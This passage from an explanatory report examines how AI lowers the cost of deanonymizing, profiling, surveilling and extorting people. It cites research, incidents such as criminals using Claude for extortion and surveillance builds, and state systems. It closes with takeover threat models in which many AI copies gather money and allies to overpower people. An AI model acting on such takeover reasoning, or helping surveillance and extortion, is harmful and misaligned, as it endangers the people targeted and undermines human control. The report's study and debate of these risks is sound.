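Adding candidates made the task only gradually harder. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55 per cent with 89,000. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45 per cent with a million candidates and 27 per cent with 100 million, though nobody has tested the method on pools that large.

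### Why these people were easier to find than most

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their account to their real name. They had little reason to hide, and probably wrote more freely about their jobs, schools and cities than someone concealing their identity would. Their posts therefore probably revealed more than usual even after the direct identifiers were removed. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for typical accounts for this reason.

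In another of their experiments, people who revealed more were easier to identify across forums. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both a large general forum and smaller specialised ones, and tried to match the two sets of posts using only the films. At 90 per cent precision, the method matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

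The team expects precision to carry over better than recall. A well-designed attack should return no match for people it cannot identify, so a cautious user would cause a missed match more often than a wrong one. This is plausible for people who write little, but less certain for people who plant false details about themselves.

The figures may also be too low, because the team used models from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

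### What two other studies found

Two more studies from 2026 help show how far these results apply to people who had not revealed their names. All three teams studied the same interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Anthropic published the transcripts in December 2025 after removing some identifying details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published research and had an agent look for the publications. The agent found the right publication for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the scientist interviewed. A paper with five authors would only narrow the choice to five people.

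The agent had reported very high confidence in seven matches. Li rejected one because the research the scientist described was probably still unpublished, though the agent had found earlier papers by much the same group.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six of the scientists, but could not tell whether these were the same six. They then tried to identify people from search histories and conversations with ChatGPT.

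| Study | Material | People or works identified | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News accounts | 226 | Users' own links |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of the interviews | 9, plus 2 apparent errors | By hand |
| Li | 24 of the interviews | 6 | By hand |
| Ko and colleagues | The same set of interviews | 6 | By hand |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | 10 | By hand |
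| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 | Known group of users |

Between 5 and 7 per cent of the 125 scientists were identifiable in these studies, compared with 67 per cent of the Hacker News users. The interviews are a more realistic test because the scientists had not published their names beside their words. But scientists also publish detailed accounts of their work, which an agent can match to the interviews. Someone who doesn't publish such accounts, such as a plumber, would be harder to identify from a description of their work.

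The search histories and ChatGPT conversations were not typical either. Ko and colleagues chose the 40 histories from more than 1.6 million that AOL released in 2006, looking for people who kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. The ChatGPT conversations came from a group of at most 12 people connected to the research team. The team says its cases show that such identification can happen, but not how often it does.

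Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack, which allows a fairer comparison between AI and the older technique. They gave each method a few slightly inaccurate film ratings and tested whether it could find the matching person among 1,000. With two ratings, the older technique succeeded 56 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5 79 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53 per cent. With eight ratings, all three succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

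For tidy data, AI is only somewhat better than a specialist's program. Its main advantage is that the attacker doesn't need the specialist. The agents in the Netflix test worked from plain-language instructions, and Li got similar results by typing requests into ordinary chatbots.

An AI can identify someone even when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave models two invented sets of customer records, one without names, and asked a harmless business question. Claude 4.5 worked out which person appeared in both sets in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rate to 7 per cent for Claude and zero for GPT-5, but made both models less useful for the task. An attacker running an open-weight model could leave the instruction out.

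### From a name to a dossier

Once a watcher knows a person's name, an AI agent can collect everything else that is public about them. Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when facts about them are public but too scattered for anyone to bother gathering. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) measured how much of that protection is left.

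*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes a study that compared an AI agent with three professional investigators, who could use their usual tools, including AI. The agent and the investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators spent about four hours on each volunteer and scored 55 per cent on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78 per cent for $70.

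Seven volunteers is a small sample, and the test covered only online research. A real investigator can also telephone a neighbour or wait outside a house.

The agent then wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at roughly $100 each. The 89 people who read theirs rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the same work. One dossier revealed an affair, because the agent had found that two relationships overlapped. Another contained a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere online.

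According to 爱范儿, 97 per cent of the volunteers also found at least one mistake in the dossiers. One family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent identified the account as a volunteer's sister. It wrongly accused someone else of exaggerating their achievements. Volunteers judged that 13 per cent of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm.

At $100 each, AI-generated dossiers on 50 million people would cost $5 billion. Human investigators charging the rates in the study would cost about $110 billion, even if a country had enough of them. A rich government could pay for the AI dossiers but would have little reason to profile everyone in such depth. It could generate short summaries of most people and full dossiers only on those who caught its attention.

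Planting false information gives little protection, judging by one volunteer who tried it. The volunteer changed details on social media and thanked an invented girlfriend in a research paper. The agent concluded that the volunteer was deliberately leaving false information. Checking whether the girlfriend existed used only an extra 5 per cent of its budget.

A model may be able to identify people who write a lot in public without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) describes a test in which models saw a single text and had no web access. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 unpublished reviews of research papers. It also gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in a year.

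A model's success at identifying authors from their writing depends on how much of that writing was in its training data, so it is unlikely to identify someone who has never written much online. Success also varies widely between models. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named only 5.4 per cent of the reviewers.

Deanonymization matters most for data without names attached, such as forum posts and location trails. A spy who has taken over a phone seldom needs it, because they can usually identify the owner from what is on the phone, but they may struggle with the amount of material they have to go through.

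### The cost of reading what a billion people say

Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. At 250 words a minute, a human reader would need just over an hour to finish the transcript. Reading a billion such transcripts a day would take more than 130 million people working eight hours each.

If a cheap language model costs $0.10 per million tokens, processing a day of one person's data costs about $0.002. Doing this for a billion people would cost about $2 million a day, or less than $800 million a year, which is less than several governments spend on intelligence.

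The recordings are much larger than the transcripts. Sixteen hours of audio takes up about 115 megabytes at 16 kilobits a second, a lower quality than in the earlier example of a million phones. A billion people would produce 115 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

The table adds the other costs. All the prices are round assumptions, chosen to show which tasks cost more than others.

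| Task | Assumed price | One person, per day | A billion people, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.002 | $2 million |
| Storing the audio | $15 per terabyte of disk | $0.002 | $2 million |
| Turning speech into text | $0.01 per hour of speech | $0.02 | $18 million |
| Sending the audio over mobile networks | $1 per gigabyte | $0.12 | $115 million |

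On these assumptions, sending the audio costs more than 50 times as much as reading the transcript. Each phone's owner would unknowingly pay much of the cost of sending it, but might notice an extra 3.5 gigabytes of data use a month, and the mobile operator might notice sooner. The watcher would first have to get control of a billion microphones, which nobody is known to have come close to doing.

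The watcher could send much less data by transcribing speech on the phone. A day's transcript is about 100 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth the size of the audio. But transcription would use the phone's battery, and the watcher would still have to control the phone.

A better model, at $5 per million tokens, would cost about $105 million a day to read a billion transcripts, nearly as much as sending the audio. A watcher could avoid most of that cost by having the cheap model read everything and pass 1 per cent to the better one, which would add about $1 million a day. Lermen and colleagues saved money in a similar way by having a cheap model choose each match and a stronger one check it.

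Listening to a whole population is therefore limited by how much audio can be collected and transmitted, rather than by how much can be read. Emails and unencrypted messages avoid that limit for anyone with access to the companies that store them. The messages are already text and in one place, so the watcher only has to read them.

Even when AI makes collected data inexpensive to analyze, the analysis may be inaccurate. A phone in a coat pocket picks up muffled speech, the television and other people's conversations. A model working from a transcript of that audio could mistake a joke for a threat or a line from a film for a confession. Such mistakes matter little in a summary of one person's day, but they accumulate when a program searches data on millions of people for something rare.

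### Why a good detector mostly flags innocent people

Suppose one person in 100,000 is planning a violent attack, and a government wants to find these people with a program that reads everyone's conversations. The program is 99 per cent accurate, meaning it flags 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people with 500 plotters, the program flags 495 of the plotters. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 500,000 people, so a flagged person has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

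The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the thing is before anyone looks for it. When almost everyone is innocent, a small error rate among the innocent produces far more names than a high success rate among the guilty. The same program does much better with something common:

| How common the trait is | People who have it | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 495 | About 500,000 |
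| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 49,500 | About 500,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 million | 990,000 | 490,000 |

If one person in 50 supports a banned party, two-thirds of the people on the list support it. Mass spying is therefore much better for finding a government's critics than terrorists.

#### Base rates in deanonymization

The same problem affects attempts to name anonymous accounts, because many accounts have no match in the data an attacker holds. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for it. Let *π* be the share of accounts that have a match and *R* the recall. Let *W* be the share of accounts with a match to which the attacker gives the wrong name, and *F* the share of accounts without a match to which it gives any name at all. Then:

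precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

When *π* is small, the last term dominates unless *F* is tiny. The team calculated that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, its method could find 9 per cent of matchable accounts at 90 per cent precision by guessing only when it was extremely confident.

This result needs more caution than the others. The formula gives it only if *F* is no more than about one in a million. The team tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match, so the figure must rest on the method making no false matches among them at that level of confidence. Even with no errors in 5,000 tests, the true rate could be 3 in 5,000, for example, in which case fewer than 2 per cent of the method's matches would be right. The team presents its conclusion about rare matches as a conjecture.

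#### Who has to care about false alarms

A police force that wants only the plotters has to check 500,000 people to find 495. At one day per person, the checks would occupy more than 2,000 officers for a year. Judges would be unlikely to approve searches on evidence that is wrong 999 times in 1,000, and the officers would soon stop taking the list seriously.

AI can also do some of the checking. Dossiers on all 500,000 people would cost about $50 million. If a second test were also 99 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave 490 plotters and about 5,000 innocent people flagged. A third such test would leave 485 plotters and about 50 innocent people.

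But tests that use the same material tend to make the same mistakes. Every model that reads the transcript could wrongly flag a crime writer who dictates a murder scene. A useful second test needs different evidence, such as where the writer went or what they bought, so a watcher with several kinds of data can reduce false alarms more than one with only recordings. Even then, 99 per cent accuracy is a generous assumption for detecting something as rare as planning an attack, because a program would have few real cases to learn from.

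None of this restrains an actor who doesn't mind being wrong. A fraudster who writes to 500,000 people because a program thinks they are lonely loses only what he spent on messages to those who aren't. A government that wants to frighten its critics can punish everyone on the list. Even if almost all of its victims were innocent, people would still have a strong reason to keep quiet, because criticising the government would raise their chance of punishment from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

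## How knowledge about individuals becomes harm to many

Knowledge of a person's debt or affair injures that person only when somebody or something acts on it, and the means they use largely determine how many people they can hurt.

| What carries the harm | Typical harms | What each further victim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Fraud, blackmail, threats | An address, and a victim who responds |
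| Accounts and money | Theft, impersonation | A login, and a way past the bank's checks |
| Institutions | Arrest, dismissal, refusal of services | Officials who will act |
| Connected devices | Loss of heating, an unlocked door | A device that can do damage, and control of it |
| Physical force | Injury or death | A person, weapon or machine near the victim |

### The blackmail of 20,000 patients

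One of the largest known attempts to blackmail individuals did not need AI. In October 2020, a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, began emailing patients and threatening to publish their therapy notes unless they paid €200 in bitcoin, or €500 if they delayed. In 2024 a Finnish court convicted a man of more than 20,000 attempted extortions, but only 20 extortions in which the victim had paid. He denied the charges and appealed.

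If one patient in a thousand paid €200, the blackmailer earned an average of 20 cents per patient. The patients had little reason to pay, since he had already published some of the records and the police advised against paying. His low income is a poor measure of the harm, because people who refused to pay could still find their therapy notes online.

The blackmailer made much the same demand of everyone. Someone who read each file first could pick out the worst secrets and the richest victims, but reading 33,000 files would take one person years.

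### What a model found in the Enron emails

AI could do that reading, according to Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They start from a simple model of what an attack is worth to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit

Criminals have had to choose between studying a few victims closely and treating many alike. Ransomware, which keeps a victim's files scrambled until they pay, suits the second approach because almost everyone wants their files back. The team argues that AI lets criminals attack many people and still tailor each attack.

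The researchers tested this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails have been public for years. The researchers gave each employee's emails to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. With no further help, the model correctly worked out that one married employee was having an affair with a colleague. It had to combine clues from many messages, such as errands discussed with his wife and secret meetings with the colleague.

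Processing all the emails this way would cost several thousand dollars, and no other model the team tried could reliably find the affair. Some of their other searches were much cheaper:

| Search | What the model found | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in the Enron emails | More than 600, with over 95% precision | $60 to $100 |
| Incriminating talk in 680 Enron recordings | Three conversations | Up to $15 |
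| Financial documents in a million web images | 12 images with sensitive information | $10,000 |
| Flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions | Three serious flaws | $270 |

The team judged the image search and the search for extension flaws too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals in 2025. The image search cost more than $800 for each useful picture. Finding each extension flaw cost only $90, but each extension had fewer than 1,000 users. An ordinary program could also find passwords more cheaply, returning about 300 for $1.50, though nearly a third of its results were wrong.

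Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, and prices have fallen since. At the $0.10 assumed earlier for a cheap model, a $3,000 bill would fall to $100, or 67 cents per employee. That is still about three times what the Vastaamo blackmailer earned per patient, so reading everyone's email would pay only if tailored threats earned more than his did. The team did not test this, because they did not blackmail anyone. They also warn that people wrote different things in emails 25 years ago, so the number of secrets in the Enron collection is a poor guide to what a modern inbox contains.

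### What extortionists have done since

Criminals were soon using AI in similar ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months after the study, describes a criminal who used Claude Code over about a month to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude examined the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim might pay, then wrote ransom notes that mentioned the victim's finances and the regulations it might have broken. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Claude also drew up plans that included blackmailing individuals named in the data.

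Самусенко (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели*, reports that a criminal group called TITAN claims to have built an AI that can search 700 gigabytes of stolen files in under an hour, find the most damaging ones and calculate the largest ransom the victim company can afford. The security firm Positive Technologies relayed the claim, but it originated with the group, which benefits from seeming formidable.

For *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, Snape (2026) interviewed two lawyers at the firm Kennedys, who said that established ransomware groups had recently begun sending victims AI-written analyses of the victims' legal risks. One analysis listed the maximum possible fines without considering what kind of data the criminals had taken, but an alarming analysis can put pressure on a company even if it is wrong. The lawyers said the tactic was not yet widespread, and they could not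 tell whether the criminals had read the files.

AI also helps criminals get from one victim to many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Shao (2026) covered the case in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, a headline close to Carlini and colleagues' prediction that cheaper attacks would make smaller targets profitable.

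All these extortionists targeted organisations, and there is no public evidence of anyone using AI to blackmail large numbers of individuals with their own secrets. Organisations are probably more lucrative targets. One company might pay €500,000. A blackmailer demanding €200 from each person would have to threaten 2.5 million people to make that much, if the same share of them paid as in the Vastaamo case.

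### Emptying accounts

A thief with access to someone's account does not need the victim to respond. In April 2025 criminals tried stolen passwords on several Australian pension funds. AustralianSuper, the largest, said the criminals had used the passwords of up to 600 members, and four members lost a total of A$500,000. Australians generally cannot withdraw this money until they are at least 60, which protected most of the others.

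Operating a stolen account used to take either a person or a program written for that website. Carlini and colleagues had a model use a large bank's website as a logged-in customer, and it arranged a $500 transfer for about $3 in computing costs. The bank asks for a second confirmation before paying anyone new, so the transfer would not have gone through against the customer's wishes. That check protects customers less if the attacker also controls the phone they use to confirm payments.

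Thieves also need somewhere to send the money. Banks can freeze suspicious accounts, so a gang robbing a million people would need many of them. Cryptocurrency avoids this problem, which helps explain why the criminals using Coruna searched iPhones for cryptocurrency wallets.

Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to FBI figures quoted in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). Victims reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2024. The AI figure is probably too low, since many victims cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

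### Detention in Xinjiang

A government can do much more with the same knowledge because it has police, courts and prisons. The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch found that it combines data about people and flags those it rates as potential threats. Officials then decide what to do with the people it flags, and have sent some to political education camps.

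Human Rights Watch obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The Jakarta Post (2020) reported that the system had flagged most of them for legal behaviour, such as calling relatives abroad or repeatedly switching off their phones. The authorities had detained only about 10 per cent for terrorism or extremism.

According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The New Arab's *China using facial recognition, big data to track and detain Uighur Muslims* (2020) put the number of people in the camps at up to one million, though it is unclear how many of them the system had selected. China's government has described the camps as vocational training centres that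 prevent extremism and dismissed the leaked documents as fabrications.

False alarms did little to limit the detentions, because the authorities were willing to detain people for legal behaviour. The need for staff and buildings limited the detentions more. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year while expanding this system, and the government also had to build and guard the camps.

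Some institutional punishments need far fewer staff. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou gave red Covid health codes to 1,317 bank customers, many of whom had hoped to protest about their frozen savings. At the time, people in China needed a green code on their phones to travel or enter public buildings. Guards and ticket inspectors were already checking everyone's code, so the officials did not have to arrest anyone. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials.

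### AI in state surveillance

Governments have begun using AI to choose whom to act against. Anthropic found that Chinese users linked to the security services had Claude name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request. Anthropic also banned accounts belonging to two Iranian security units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, about one in every 14,000.

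The widest system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. A single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build it. The system can generate a dossier on the user of any phone number, and the consultant removed the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the system was already running on other models on local computers.

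Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. One Chinese religious affairs office had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

The public evidence is much stronger on AI selecting people than on what happens to them afterwards. For instance, nobody has published a count of the people Mali detained because of the platform. An office that produces thousands of investigations a month still needs police officers to question the people it names.

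### Harm through connected devices

In January 2024, hackers sent false commands to the controllers of a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in freezing weather, according to the security firm Dragos. The outage probably affected tens of thousands of people.

The hackers did not need to know anything about the residents, because an attack on a shared heating system harms everyone connected to it. Spying on individuals adds little to such an attack. It is more useful against a single home, where an attacker could, for example, learn when the owner is away and unlock the door then.

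Criminals may have gained some control over devices in many homes at once. Anthropic reports that extortionists who broke into an energy company claimed they could change the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes. They might have been able to stop people from charging their cars, though circuit breakers should prevent more serious damage. Most homes contain few connected devices that could injure anyone.

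### Choosing targets in Gaza

The most serious allegations about AI and physical force concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The clues included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often.

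The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A second system reportedly alerted the army when a target arrived home, where an air strike could also kill his family.

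The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must check each target independently under international law and its own rules. Outsiders cannot establish how many people the army killed because of Lavender.

If the officers' account is accurate, AI removed much of the work of choosing targets, but each attack still required an aircraft and a bomb. The officers said the army used unguided bombs against low-ranking suspects because it did not want to waste more expensive ones on them. Israel could strike so many people because it already had an air force, control of Gaza's airspace and extensive intelligence on the population.

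An actor without such forces gets much less from a list of targets. Anthropic found an Iran-linked user compiling targeting handbooks on US naval forces. The handbooks included personnel names taken from captions on public photographs. The names alone could help with threats or phishing, but an attack on a ship would require weapons that could reach it.

### Why physical harm costs more per victim

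The cost of harming *n* people is roughly *F* + *cn*, where *F* is the cost of preparing the attack and *c* is the cost of each additional victim. Software can make *c* tiny. Sending threatening emails to 50 million people at one cent each would cost $500,000. If each arrest took two officers one day, 100,000 officers would need almost three years to arrest the same 50 million people, and imprisoning them would take additional resources.

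Software may be only a small part of an attack that uses electronics to hurt people. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon. Two-way radios exploded the next day, and the two attacks together killed dozens of people and injured about 3,000. A message set off the pagers, but hacking ordinary pagers would not have had the same effect. Israel had first hidden explosives in these pagers and arranged for Hezbollah to buy them.

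Drones could reduce the number of people needed for physical attacks. A country can make more than two million of them in a year, as Ukraine did in 2024. AI that flies drones would remove the need for pilots, and with it the chance that a pilot refuses an order. But someone still has to build each drone, arm it and get it within range of a victim.

### Fear without punishment

A government may be able to control most people through fear of being watched, without punishing them. Schneier argues that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. If so, a watcher could harm a whole population by doing little beyond the surveillance itself.

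Some evidence supports this. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. After Edward Snowden's leaks about American mass surveillance in June 2013, traffic to them fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison. Reading the articles was legal, and hardly any readers could have expected punishment. News events can also change what people look up, but Penney did not find the same drop in articles on less sensitive subjects.

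In an October 2013 survey of 520 American writers by the writers' organisation PEN, 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to answer.

In an experiment published as *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made those who thought such monitoring was justified less willing to express opinions they believed were unpopular.

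These studies suggest that surveillance can silence some people even when no one is punished, but most of the writers and Wikipedia readers carried on as before. The effect may be larger where people have seen neighbours arrested, since a threat is more believable when the government sometimes carries it out. All three studies took place in democracies or drew mainly on people living in them, so they provide little evidence of how much larger the effect might be elsewhere.

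Fear also works only if people know or suspect that someone is watching, so a secret operation cannot rely on it. A government that watches openly can discourage people from protecting themselves. The system in Xinjiang flagged people who kept switching off their phones, and Mali's platform flags people who use encryption, so trying to avoid surveillance can attract police attention.

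## What a government, a criminal group and an AI acting alone would each need

One consultant with an AI model could build Mali's surveillance platform because the state apparently gave the platform access to all three phone networks and had police to act on the results. A criminal group would have had to steal the phone records. An AI acting alone would have had to steal them too, and would also have needed computers to run on.

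| | Government | Criminal group | AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Can demand or buy records on almost everyone | Stolen or bought, with large gaps | Whatever its users let it see |
| Device access | Spyware licences, seized phones and compulsory apps | Leaked exploits, weak passwords and tricks | Permissions people have given it, and its own hacking skill |
| Computing power | Can buy enough | Rents or steals it | Runs on computers that belong to someone else |
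| Money | Taxes | Must come from the victims | Starts with none |
| Means of doing harm | Police, courts and prisons | Fraud, theft and blackmail | Messages and accounts, and physical force only through people or machines |
| Likely point of failure | Courts, elections or staff who refuse | The attack earns less than it costs | People notice and stop it while it is still weak |

### A government

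A government could easily afford the computing. At the prices assumed earlier, a cheap model could read a day's speech from 50 million people for about $105,000, or less than $40 million a year. Recording all that speech is harder, but phone records, purchased location data and messages stored by cloud companies supply much of the missing information.

A government can also order its own software onto people's phones, which requires neither an exploit chain nor secrecy. In 2017, officials in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, told residents to install Jingwang Weishi, an app that searched phones for banned files. Since September 2025, Russia has required sellers of new phones to preinstall Max, a state-backed messaging app that lacks WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption.

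Courts and legislatures can stop a surveillance programme even when it works technically. For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, an appeals court ruled it unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the following month.

Officials can refuse to take part. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials and the director of the FBI were ready to resign over warrantless NSA surveillance. President George W. Bush suspended the bulk collection of internet records, but a secret court let it resume four months later.

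AI lets a government spy on its population with the cooperation of fewer people, so fewer are in a position to hinder it by refusing. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180. A modern equivalent could leave most of the reading and filing to software, but it would still need people to make arrests and run prisons.

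### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The company that supplies the AI can refuse too. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department, signed in 2024 and renewed in 2025, ruled out using its model Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that in late February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and that Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In early March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors'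 work for the department.

The Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the government uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The department also had a practical worry, because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

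In its court complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic said that Claude could not "safely or reliably" be used for either purpose. It also said that the department had previously agreed to both limits, and that the government was punishing the company for its views. Amodei also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. AI can combine the records that agencies buy without a warrant into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If buying the records is lawful, a contract that allows every lawful use allows that too. Amodei does not object to military AI in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his view that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

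Anthropic and the government have each won once in court. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, MeriTalk reported. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block national security work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Both cases concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so neither settled what surveillance the government may carry out with AI.

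A government can replace an unwilling AI supplier more easily than an unwilling police force. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Anthropic's deadline, although it said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. A government can also use open-weight models, which have no supplier who can refuse. Anthropic's disputed clause would have protected only Americans.

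### A criminal group

Criminals can rent tools they could not make themselves. Subscriptions to Lumma, a program that steals passwords and login cookies from Windows computers, started at about $250 a month. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 computers in two months of 2025. The company helped seize about 2,300 of the web addresses Lumma depended on, but Lumma's operators were active again within weeks.

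Unlike a government, a criminal group cannot order a phone company to hand over its records, and it has to earn back what it spends on spying. If AI cut the cost of infecting a phone to $4, as in the earlier example, infecting 50 million phones would cost $200 million. At 30 cents a phone, about what the South Korean hackers made per camera, the group would earn only $15 million. Emptying bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets can earn far more per victim.

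A thief also has little reason to keep watching. A bank login is worth no more after a year of watching than after a day, and each extra day gives the owner or a security company another chance to notice. Prolonged watching makes sense mainly when the criminal is selling the private material itself, as with the South Korean videos.

Hacking can also be profitable when a government is the customer. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They said China's security agencies had paid the company between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Even at the lower price, breaking into the inboxes of 50 million people would cost $500 billion.

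Fraud is easier to expand, and its main limit has been labour. In 2023 the UN's human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia were being forced to run online scams. Language models can write scam messages and keep thousands of conversations going, so a much smaller gang could defraud as many people, though it would still have to move the money.

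### The case that an AI could succeed alone

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2022 Cold Takes essay and now works at Anthropic, argues that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to overpower them. His argument is about numbers:

1. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it.
2. Whoever trains the first AI with roughly human abilities could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
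3. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more.
4. If the copies worked together against people, they could gather enough money, human allies and equipment to win.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large and skilled population on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry. He concedes that being able to switch off the servers would help, but doubts it would be enough once AI systems were running much of the economy. He deliberately leaves aside why AI systems would want to do this.

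In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI system can end up with goals that nobody chose, because companies train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece. Such a system, they argue, could have a motive to harm people without hating them, if its goals required resources that people need. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how an AI far more intelligent than humans would win. Similarly, a person playing a top chess program can safely predict that they will lose, but not which moves the program will make.

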